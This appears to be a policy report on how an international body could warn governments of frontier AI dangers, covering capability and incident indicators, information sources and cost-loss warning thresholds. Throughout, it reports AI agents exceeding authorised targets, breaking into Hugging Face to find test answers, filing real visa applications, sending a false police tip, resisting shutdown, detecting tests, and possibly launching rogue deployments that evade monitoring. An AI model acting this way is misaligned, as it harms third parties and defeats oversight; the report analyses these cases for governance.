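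One possible indicator is the number of previously unknown flaws a model finds in real software. In November 2026, OpenAI limited a model called GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. It had found 81 such flaws, all high-severity, in the Firefox web browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. This count is hard to dismiss as an artefact of an artificial test, but it is a poor measure to track over time because it depends on how long the testers searched and how many flaws were left to find. Finding flaws also helps the browser's makers, who can then repair them.

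Biological danger is harder to measure. In an uplift trial, researchers give one group of volunteers an AI model and another group only ordinary resources such as the internet, then compare how well they carry out harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills to dangerous ones. The difference between the groups is the uplift. This is a more direct measure than a written exam because it tests whether people can use a model's advice in a real laboratory, where they have to handle equipment and samples can become contaminated. But a trial takes months to organise and run, so two or three newer models may have replaced the one tested by the time the results are ready. A trial with novices also reveals little about how much the model would help a trained biologist.

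### Behaviour that nobody asked for

A skilled model is more worrying if it also deceives its users, cheats or ignores limits. Testers look for these tendencies by giving a model a goal and a chance to misbehave. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites laboratory cases in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. But leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

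If the rate of misbehaviour in tests falls from one model to the next, the new model may be better behaved, or it may be better at noticing that it is being tested. This rate is an awkward basis for a warning trigger, since it can fall because the danger has grown.

Tests of similar behaviour can give conflicting results, as they did for GPT-6 Astra. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Later that month, The Next Web reported that in the UK institute's tests, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3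 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The tests differed, so both results can be correct. Astra is also better at hacking, and may have completed attacks that Sol would have tried but failed to complete. But a warning body with only OpenAI's figure would have concluded that the problem was solved.

### AI's share of AI research

If AI systems speed up the development of their successors, every other indicator will move faster and governments will have less time between a warning and the harm. AI's contribution to AI research may therefore be the most valuable indicator, but it is also one of the hardest to check because the work happens inside a few companies.

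OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete research tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of work, at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

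Supporters and sceptics can both use these figures. Success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. But Naam observes that at the stricter standard of 80 per cent success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart would suggest. A low rate of complete success suggests that people remain necessary, but it does not prove that AI contributes little, because a company can hand over half-finished work to an agent and still save time.

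METR examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and published their findings on 5 November. Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, they estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3, which allows for more than statistical error, and its rough estimate that AI accounted for 80 per cent of the acceleration.

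METR pointed out weaknesses in its own figure. The index measures tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. But the estimate could be too low for the coming year if AI takes over more of the research.

The estimate has also risen quickly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi traces it from at least 1.5 in September to about 1.7 in the documentation for a later Anthropic model, and then to 1.9. Infobae explains that METR's figure was higher than the previous one because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released. An outsider tracking only public models would therefore have seen a slower pace, and seen it later.

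The investigation's most dramatic figure, and its least reliable, comes from informal polls in which Anthropic employees with access to the company's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. The gap between 12 and 1.9 shows that self-reports can be far off even when nobody intends to mislead.

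Outsiders cannot fully check the better number either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a note that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic of rapid self-improvement who complained that the report "is missing too much".

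### Thresholds, private and shared

Some developers' safety frameworks promise stronger precautions when a model reaches certain levels of capability. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. Such a declaration could reach a warning body early, but the developer itself defines the level, measures the model's capability and decides whether the model has reached that level.

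Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how hard that last decision can be. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it as two conditions. Progress must have reached, or be about to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

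METR's best estimate is just below two, and two is well within its interval, so the evidence fits either view. The estimate and interval might also change with a different choice of period for the "fastest sustained rate". Outside testing does not automatically settle such questions either. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, it looked for signs of faster research but did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies.

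Shared thresholds would at least stop each company from setting its own. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposed them before the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its paper *AI risk thresholds* recommends that governments start with rough, qualitative levels and refine them into numbers later. The levels would combine training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, with dangerous abilities such as helping to synthesise biological agents, replicating itself and improving its own code. The think tank points out that regulators in radiology and food safety also relied on expert consensus when they had little experimental data.

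The case for starting early is reasonable, since the measurements may never become good enough to satisfy everyone, but a vague threshold leaves room for dispute. "Able to replicate itself" could mean that a model copied its files once in a laboratory, or that it could survive on the internet while people tried to remove it. Governments would need to agree on which they meant before a model did either.

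OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since suggested a more exact common measure, perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower value is better. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI published its own values and proposed that developers use the measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards.

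Perplexity takes little computation to measure and needs no tasks that models might saturate or cheat on. Its main defect is that it covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later stages that teach it to reason and act. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little although they came out almost three years apart. A body that relied on perplexity would have seen almost none of the progress made in that time. Companies also divide text into units differently and use different data, so their values cannot be compared directly without a common procedure.

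### Computing power and incident counts

Training compute is the earliest indicator, because a company has to plan for it before the model exists. Measuring it also doesn't depend on how the model behaves. CFG cites an American executive order with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the one in the EU's AI Act. The data belong to the developers and the firms that rent them chips. Outsiders can roughly estimate a data centre's size from satellite images and electricity use, but they can't tell what the company is doing in it.

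In 2026 it became clear that compute is a weak indicator on its own. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic, so a body that tracked only compute would have missed it. A fixed compute threshold also corresponds to a more capable model each year, as companies learn to get more from each operation. Compute is still useful for deciding which companies to watch.

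Incident counts cover events that really happened, which makes them persuasive to people who distrust laboratory tests. But they depend heavily on how hard anyone looks. Anthropic found its three break-ins, about one for every 47,000 test runs, only because it went looking. Had it not looked, the count would have been lower even though the danger was the same.

A new duty to report incidents would make the count jump in its first year even if nothing had become more dangerous. The count would also rise if more agents were at work. If a company used ten times as many agents, each half as likely to escape, the expected number of escapes would be five times higher. That is an increase in danger in one sense, but it may call for a different response than an increase caused by worse agents. To tell the two apart, a registry would need to collect the number of runs as well as the number of failures.

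### What moves before the harm

A warning body would see these indicators at different times. It could learn of a large training run months before the model was finished, and of faster AI research while the next models were still in development. Tests of hacking or deception require a model to test, but they still precede its release if the testers have access. Reports of damage come last. In general, the earlier an indicator moves, the less it reveals about the harm to come. A hospital that heard about a huge training run, for example, would have plenty of time to prepare but wouldn't know what to prepare for.

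This rule applies only partly to near misses. An agent that breaks out of a test and does no lasting damage has still failed in a specific way that engineers can try to repair. Its failure may also precede a similar one by a more capable agent. LeCun and the signatories of the October letter disagree about whether it does, and a few years of well-kept records could help to settle the question.

Almost all of these indicators measure what models can do, but capability is only part of risk. If two models are equally good at hacking, one that anybody can download is more dangerous than one that a company offers only to a few vetted customers. A warning triggered by capability alone would also eventually apply to every frontier developer, and better safeguards could not lift it, so governments would soon learn to ignore it. They still cannot leave capability out, because safeguards can fail suddenly.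 If thieves copied a model and removed its restrictions, the damage they could do would depend on its capability.

For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and private information about how the companies used them. It assessed together what the models could do, whether they might act against their developers' wishes, and how well the companies monitored them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises one conclusion, that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge. This conclusion is closer to what a government needs than any benchmark score, because it describes a specific harm and covers whether anyone would notice it. However, it rests on expert judgement, which is harder to turn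 into a numerical trigger.

A few measurements bear directly on safeguards. One is how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, since reading that reasoning is one way companies can monitor it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50 per cent horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the model came close to saturating the test. The same researchers' median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, had been that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028. A model with a longer horizon could plan more of its work where no human reader would see it.

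## How would the body get its information?

The most revealing evidence about frontier AI is also the hardest for outsiders to get: unreleased models, logs of what AI agents did inside the companies, and near misses that nobody outside noticed. A few developers in the United States and China hold almost all of it. The two countries agreed in September 2026 to tell each other about AI incidents, but *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, points out that neither government gets the necessary information from its own companies. No federal law requires American developers to report incidents or dangerous capabilities. The Chinese state has wide powers over its technology firms, but many of the country's best technical experts work at private institutes that cannot demand a company's strongest models or read its internal logs.

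An international body would have to piece its information together from several channels, and developers control most of them.

### What companies choose to disclose

Voluntary disclosure costs governments nothing and can reveal events that no outsider would have understood. Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model was told to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted that instead. Officials who saw the applications would have had little reason to suspect an AI test.

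But disclosure can come late, either because a company is slow to discover an incident or because it is slow to report one. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October, so nearly all the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew. In Australia, an OpenAI agent gained access to government health data in June. According to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, OpenAI learned of this in August but informed the government only in mid-September. If companies had been required to report incidents within 24 hours of discovery, the Australian government would have learned of the access about a month sooner. The rule would have shortened the Philadelphia delay much less, because Anthropic needed better monitoring to discover the false tip earlier.

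OpenAI and Anthropic later told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary. CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency, quicker information-sharing* says that the minister K Shanmugam asked the large developers for "full transparency immediately". He reported "an attitude of cooperation" but no firm commitment. Companies that signed the Paris Call in November did promise early warnings, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

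Relying on companies to volunteer information also distorts the record. Anthropic searched its old test runs, but a company that never does so has nothing to disclose, so a warning body could easily mistake the most candid developer for the most dangerous one.

### Testing before release

AI security institutes can check a developer's claims independently. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey describe an example in *Access is Not Safety*. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, behaved alarmingly in cyber tests in July, and the British institute said it had never before seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. A warning body would want to hear about such a result within days.

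The institute's access depends on voluntary agreements, however, and events in September 2026 showed that it also depends on the White House. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month, Politico revealed that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it had not lost all access.

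The American reasoning had some merit. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, an official explains that the government wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. A model that is good at finding software flaws will find them in American agencies' systems too. But every week of American review shortens the time foreign testers have before release. The main US testing agency also has an annual budget of $15 million, against almost $90 million for the British institute, according to Delo.

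The block ended on 12 October, when Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again receive models early. The institute was already testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (quoted in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

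The dispute is discouraging for an international body. Britain is a close American ally with the best-funded institute of its kind, yet a request from the White House was enough to put its access in doubt. European organisations had a similar experience in June. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey recount that Anthropic opened Mythos 5 to the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO, among others. Ten days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, and the department did not lift the order until 1 July. A body with Chinese and Russian members would have a weaker claim to access than Britain or these European organisations.

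The body might do better to collect findings from the institutes than to ask for the models. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* of 12 November was a small step in this direction. In it, the two countries undertook to explore exchanging knowledge of advanced AI's capabilities and risks. The British institute would still have to keep any promises of confidentiality it had made to developers.

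### Legal duties to report

A law can make companies disclose information they would rather withhold. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. According to Ziosi and colleagues (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, the law lets companies design their own precautions because they hold most of the technical expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence, which public bodies can check.

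The Hugging Face break-in was an early test of such laws, and it exposed gaps on both sides of the Atlantic. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that Californian officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. This is probably because of how the law was drafted. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that restricted some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. For hacking, this meant physical harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. The hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face had not injured anybody. New York's bill, as it stood when California passed its law, would have covered hacking that only risked serious harm.

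OpenAI notified the EU authorities. But GovAI points out that EU rules do not require an independent investigation, and that developers do not routinely have to share what they learn with competitors. EU officials could therefore know that a break-in had occurred but have only the company's account of why. Outsiders investigated the Hugging Face case only because OpenAI agreed to it, and the investigation's limited scope left important questions open.

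GovAI wants lawmakers to cover near misses, as well as incidents in training, testing and internal use. It would require independent investigation of serious cases and specify which data developers must preserve, since investigators can do little once the logs are gone. It also asks for more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, because a victim may otherwise have a detailed record of an attack but not know which developer to contact.

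A duty to report near misses needs a boundary, or officials will receive too many trivial reports. On 16 October, three American agencies proposed one for companies that train and test AI agents. They define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise limits set by its operator. A near miss is an event that stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an agent following a hacker's hidden instructions does not count, because somebody told it what to do. The visa applications would probably qualify.

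These definitions are useful, but they are voluntary and don't cover dangerous capabilities found in testing, which a warning body would badly need to know about. If a model breaks into a simulated hospital network because its testers asked it to, the test may have revealed a grave danger, but it isn't a control incident or a near miss because the model followed its instructions. A reporting law would need a separate duty to disclose dangerous capabilities.

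The US government may yet make incident reporting compulsory. In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that reporting incidents was a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, although UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no mention of monitoring or penalties. Jay Clayton, who leads the group, has said it is considering mandatory rules, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Its recommendations are due by the start of February 2027. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that incident reporting might attract enough votes in Congress to override a presidential veto, but calls this uncertain. Australia has promised to consider its own reporting requirement. All these reports would go to national authorities, so an international body would receive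 them only if governments passed them on.

### People inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work within a company for a time, with access to its staff, internal models and records. METR studied Anthropic's unreleased models this way, but the company redacted most of the best evidence before publication. A warning body could avoid the redactions by sending its own evaluators or by seeing METR's full findings in confidence, but the company would have to consent to either.

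External auditors will soon have some access too. The companies that signed September's White House accord have promised to hire them by the end of 2026, and a committee to oversee compliance should meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). An auditor allowed to look around may find problems that no incident report would contain. But the company chooses and hires the auditor, and the accord is voluntary. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports that Hungary has suggested the EU assemble a team of independent evaluators whom governments would vet and give security clearance in advance. Clearance would make it harder for companies to refuse access on security grounds.

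Whistleblowers are the only insiders who could give the body information without anyone's permission. An employee might know that managers had ignored a failed test, or that a report to the government left out the worst part. California's SB 53 protects people who tell regulators or their employer about dangers to public safety from a catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Legislators removed contractors from that protection before the bill passed. An international body is neither a regulator nor an employer, so anyone who contacted it directly could face a serious legal risk. The body would also have to treat one person's account with caution. The best use of such an account may be to help investigators decide which records to request.

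### Research from outside

Independent researchers can test released models without permission, and victims of a break-in can disclose it themselves. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, breached companies, government testers and the developers themselves, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

Outside testing also sometimes gives an early hint. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey count METR's June report of heavy cheating by an OpenAI model as a warning, because the same model was among those that broke into Hugging Face the next month to look for the answers to their test. That is true in hindsight, but cheating on a test is very different from breaking into another company's systems, and METR's finding alone would not have led anyone to expect such an attack. OpenAI might have checked its test environment in response to the finding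 if it had been someone's job to ask.

### Singapore's pilot

On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed users of AI as another source of information. He was speaking at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission, which the Finnish and Norwegian leaders hosted to follow up their September call. He said that knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes mainly from their developers, but that governments and businesses using the models also encounter failures and near misses. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* quotes his argument that such cases "may not trigger existing reporting requirements" but still hold lessons for everyone.

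In CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*, Wong suggests starting with a small, voluntary pilot rather than an "elaborate new international architecture". Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely. They would consider a wider system only after seeing what worked.

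The plan's main strength is its modest scale, because a few countries can begin without waiting for the United States or China. User reports would also show whether a failure that looked like a local accident in Nairobi had happened in Oslo too. But the pilot would need developers' help to explain failures. If an AI agent deletes a ministry's files, the ministry knows what disappeared and when, but the developer holds most of the records that might show why.

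Progress has been slow. Finland and Norway announced that experts from interested countries would continue the discussion, but EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) notes that they gave no timetable and did not say anyone had accepted the pilot. The wider coalition has grown faster. According to The Straits Times, 11 more countries, including France, had endorsed the September call by the time of the meeting.

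### What aviation does with near misses

Wong took his model from aviation, where a disaster in 1974 had shown the danger of airlines keeping safety lessons to themselves. A United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines' pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

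Since 1976 the space agency NASA has collected reports of near misses from American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics. It removes names and other identifying details, then publishes the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, does not use the reports to punish people. It also generally waives the penalty for someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

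This works partly because a neutral third party stands between the reporter and the regulator. Hoefer describes a corresponding problem in AI, which is that a candid report of what failed and what the engineers knew would be useful to a prosecutor or a plaintiff's lawyer. GovAI therefore recommends trying out "safe harbour" arrangements, which would limit a company's legal exposure if it reported early and fully. However, a company could use such an arrangement to escape liability for recklessness. Aviation's exclusions suggest limiting protection to near misses and honest mistakes, and withholding it in cases of serious harm or deliberate concealment.

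Other parts of the comparison are weaker. NASA receives reports from many thousands of people, so removing a name usually hides who filed the report. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and a report that mentions a model's skills and the date of the test might identify the developer. Publishing reports would also be riskier, because an account of how an agent escaped could help someone else's agent do the same, while an account of two aircraft passing too close is harmless.

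### Secrecy and public warning

A warning body would constantly face a conflict between keeping sensitive information secret and telling people enough to act sensibly. Developers want to protect trade secrets, governments do not want to reveal which of their systems a model can penetrate, and evidence of a new way to make a pathogen could itself be dangerous. But a hospital manager who hears only that "a serious AI risk has emerged" cannot tell whether to disconnect the scanners or order more vaccine.

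As a compromise, the body could publish a summary and keep the evidence in a confidential annex. California does something similar for models that companies use internally. Developers send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's emergency office, which must keep them confidential. New York's bill went further and let officials inspect most of the passages that companies blacked out. The Paris Call's signatories also plan a public repository of non-sensitive risk information, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. With an annex, officials can check the evidence, but the public and any governments denied access have to take their word for it.

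Anonymous reports work better for recurring faults than for single dramatic events. A body could announce that three developers had found the same weakness in their test environments and explain how to fix it, without naming any of them. But it could not easily hide the source of a warning about the only model with a particular skill.

The remaining option is for an intermediary, like NASA, to read everything and decide what to release. To receive candid reports, it would need to be separate from anyone who might punish the senders. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) similarly distinguishes continuous sharing, which helps developers and researchers learn from each other, from formal notification to an authority. A body could handle both only if companies believed that what they shared for learning would not reach prosecutors.

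Governments would also have to trust the intermediary. When it based a warning on secret evidence, they would have to decide how far to believe it without seeing that evidence. The intermediary could let a few experts with security clearance from different countries examine the evidence and say publicly whether they agreed. This would add days, a delay that matters much more if an AI agent is already loose on the internet than if the danger is months away.

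## How early and how certain must a warning be?

A government that waits for experts to check a warning gains certainty but loses time to act. It needs less certainty when the response costs little compared with the harm, and it has less time to wait when the danger is growing fast or the response takes long to carry out. Simple formulas relate these quantities, but for frontier AI several of them are guesses.

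### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists use a simple rule to decide whether a forecast justifies protective action. Suppose the action costs *C* and prevents a loss *L* that would otherwise occur with probability *p*. Doing nothing costs *pL* on average, while acting costs *C* whatever happens. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when

*p* > *C*/*L*

Suppose a health ministry hears that a new AI model may be able to break into hospital networks. Taking the vulnerable machines offline until their makers repair them would cost €2 million, and an attack would cost €40 million. The ministry should take the machines offline if it puts the chance of an attack above 5 per cent, even though at 6 per cent it will most likely have spent the money to prevent an attack that would not have happened anyway.

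Scientists usually want much stronger evidence than this before they accept that something causes harm. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticises this habit. Under the cost-loss rule, a government that waits until it is 95 per cent sure is acting as if the response cost nearly as much as the harm.

The threshold also depends on who is deciding. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, explains that each forecast user would choose the threshold that suits their ratio of cost to loss. A Kenyan minister should act on a small probability if she only has to tell hospitals to update their software, because that costs little. The US government would need a higher probability to keep a company's best model off the market, which costs far more. A body that published its estimated probability would serve both of them better than one that only announced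 "danger" or "no danger".

A government can also lower the threshold for acting on a warning by finding a response that does less harm. In the 1970s, American regulators learned that nitrites in cured meat could form carcinogens, but a ban would have removed the meat's protection against botulism. They instead required less nitrite and an additive that blocks the reaction. According to Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of the carcinogens within a year of the start of monitoring.

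The rule assumes that the response would prevent the whole loss. If it would prevent only half, the threshold doubles. The rule also assumes that whoever pays for the response would otherwise suffer the loss. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* observes that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and short-term, while the costs of inaction are more diffuse and come later. A minister may therefore demand far more certainty than the rule requires if voters would blame her for the cost and the loss would fall on her successor.

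### Why most warnings may be false

If a warning comes without a probability, governments have to infer one from how reliable the body is. Suppose that serious harm occurs in 5 per cent of years. The body warns before 80 per cent of the harmful years (its hit rate) and, mistakenly, before 10 per cent of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). By Bayes' rule, the chance of harm after a warning is

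(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 30 per cent

If harm occurred in 50 out of 1,000 years, and the body warned before 40 of those years and before 95 of the 950 harmless ones, only 40 of its 135 warnings would be right. This is mainly because harmless years are so much more common. If harm occurred in only 1 per cent of years, and the body detected harm and raised false alarms at the same rates, about 7 per cent of its warnings would be right.

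These warnings could still be worth heeding. Suppose a response costs €1 million and prevents a loss of €10 million. A government that ignored every warning would lose €500 million over the 1,000 years. One that heeded every warning would lose €235 million, with €135 million spent on responses and €100 million lost to the ten harms the body missed.

A government would do better to ignore the body if responding cost more than 30 per cent of the loss. If responding cost less than about 1.2 per cent of the loss, the government should keep the protection in place permanently, because even a year without a warning carries a 1.2 per cent chance of harm. The body is useful to governments whose costs fall between these two levels.

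### Lead time when the danger grows exponentially

If an indicator stands at *H* and doubles every *d* months, it reaches a danger level *K* after

*d* × log₂(*K*/*H*) months

To leave *R* months for a response, the body must therefore warn when the indicator reaches *K*/2^(*R*/*d*).

An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a human. This example sets the danger level at 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. The level is purely illustrative, since nobody has shown that danger begins there. If responding to a warning takes 18 months and the horizon doubles every four months, it will double four and a half times during the response, so the body must warn when the horizon reaches about 7 hours. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the body can wait until it reaches about 27 hours.

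On the faster assumption, the moment for this warning had passed by June 2026, when METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours. But a minister who heard that the best model had reached 7 hours and the danger level was 160 would naturally think there was plenty of time.

A wrong estimate of the doubling time would give governments too little notice or too much. If the body expected seven months and warned at 27 hours, but the true doubling time was four months, governments would have about 10 months' notice instead of 18. If it expected four months and warned at 7 hours, but the true doubling time was seven months, they would have over 31 months' notice and might pay for precautions more than a year before they needed them. Governments would also lose one full doubling time of notice if danger began at 80 hours instead of 160.

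Governments have responded at very different speeds. The US order that cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 came ten days after European organisations had received the model. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce it against general-purpose models until August 2026, 64 months later. The table applies both durations to the illustrative danger level of 160 hours.

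| Response | Time needed | Warning level if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Warning level if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order | 10 days | 151 hours | 155 hours |
| Illustrative response | 18 months | 7 hours | 27 hours |
| New law, at the pace of the AI Act | 64 months | 9 seconds | 17 minutes |

No parliament would start work on a law because an AI system could do tasks that take a person nine seconds. The AI Act is a harsh comparison, since it covers far more than frontier AI and companies could start to comply before anyone could fine them. But if growth is this fast, a law started only after a warning will probably come too late. Governments could pass the law beforehand, so that after a warning they need only issue an order. An order works only where a government has power over the developer, and it may only provide time, for example for engineers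 to repair the software that a model can attack.

A warning can come too early. Black and Ashley (2011) describe research on American tornadoes in which warnings up to about 15 minutes ahead reduced casualties, but longer lead times were associated with more deaths than no warning at all. One possible explanation is that people who see no tornado soon after a warning conclude that it was a false alarm. A body that warned of an AI risk 18 months ahead would face the same problem on a larger scale. It could reduce the problem by announcing what it expected to see after six and twelve months, so that governments could check whether the danger was still growing.

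### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

If people ignore a body that has often been wrong, each false alarm makes the next true warning less useful. Roulston and Smith (2004) added this effect to the cost-loss model. If only a share *q* of people heed warnings, the expected cost of issuing a warning is *qC* + (1 − *q*)*pL*. As long as *q* stays the same, the body should still warn whenever the probability exceeds *C*/*L*. If *q* falls as false alarms become more common, it should wait for a higher probability.

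Suppose the body in the earlier example became stricter, so that it warned before only 60 per cent of harmful years but also before only 4 per cent of harmless ones. If governments heeded every warning, the total cost would be higher with the stricter body, at €268 million against €235 million. But if they heeded 90 per cent of the stricter body's warnings and only 70 per cent of the original body's, the total cost would be lower with the stricter body, at about €291 million against €315 million. The choice therefore depends on how much false alarms discourage governments from heeding later warnings.

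American tornado warnings can help answer this, because about three in four are false alarms, close to the 70 per cent in the example. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used data from 1986 to 2004 to compare areas with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado could be expected to kill 12 to 29 per cent more people and injure 14 to 32 per cent more, other things being equal. This is strong evidence about casualties but only indirect evidence about their cause, because the data did not show who had taken shelter.

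Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned residents within weeks of 17 weather events and completed 804 interviews. For every ten percentage points that a county's false-alarm ratio was higher, the odds that someone took shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39 per cent lower. But only 11 per cent of those sampled responded, and the researchers urged significant caution.

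*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a larger survey of more than 4,000 people in twelve southeastern states, found no such effect. Neither a county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely to protect themselves. But in the average respondent's county, nearly nine in ten warnings were false, so the survey may be weak evidence about what happens when a reliable system becomes unreliable.

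Both surveys also found that people have little idea how often warnings in their area are false. Almost two-thirds of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed rated the frequency of local false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. If false alarms do change behaviour, it is probably not because people keep count of them. Counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that makes people less likely to shelter.

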